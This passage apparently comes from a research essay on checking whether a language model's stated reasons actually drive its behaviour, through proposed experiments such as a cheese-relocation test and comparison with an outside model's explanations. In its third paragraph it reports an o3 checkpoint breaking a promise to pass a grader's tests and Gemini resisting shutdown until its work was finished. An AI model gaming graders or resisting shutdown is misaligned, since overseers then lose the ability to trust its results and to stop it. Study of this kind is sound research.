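A stated reason is useful when it implies a testable prediction. The value-grounded constitution justifies honesty partly by the advantage truthful AI gives Americans over foreign competitors. If this were the model's operating reason, the model should be less careful about honesty when helping a foreign company compete with an American one, even allowing for its concern that the world should trust American AI. If it were equally honest when helping either company, its honesty would probably not depend much on the stated reason, which might reassure developers.

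A simpler test could use the cheeses. Under the value-grounded constitution, the model should think better of a disliked cheese if its production moved to Wisconsin, whereas under the assigned-rules constitution such facts should change nothing. Researchers could teach both models that Époisses now comes from Wisconsin, then offer them a choice between it and another cheese without mentioning America. This would be more informative than asking the models whether the move would change their minds, because they may have learned that answer from their documents. Testing cases that the documents never discuss would be more informative still.

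Other experiments have already confirmed some stated reasons in this way. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it had to break its promise to pass the grader's tests. This reason is credible, and less likely to be a rationalisation, because the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty kept most of its promises. Gemini's references to unfinished work are also credible, because it stopped resisting shutdown once the work was done.

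If a model gives several reasons for a behaviour, researchers may have to remove all of them before the behaviour changes, because any one could be enough to produce it.

Researchers can also compare the model's explanations with an outsider's guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their readers. They could show a second model the same conversations, ask it why the first model gave each warning, and use each set of explanations to predict how the first model will reply to new plans. If the first model's explanations predict its replies no better than the second model's do, they may still be correct, but the test gives no evidence that they draw on anything the second model could not see.
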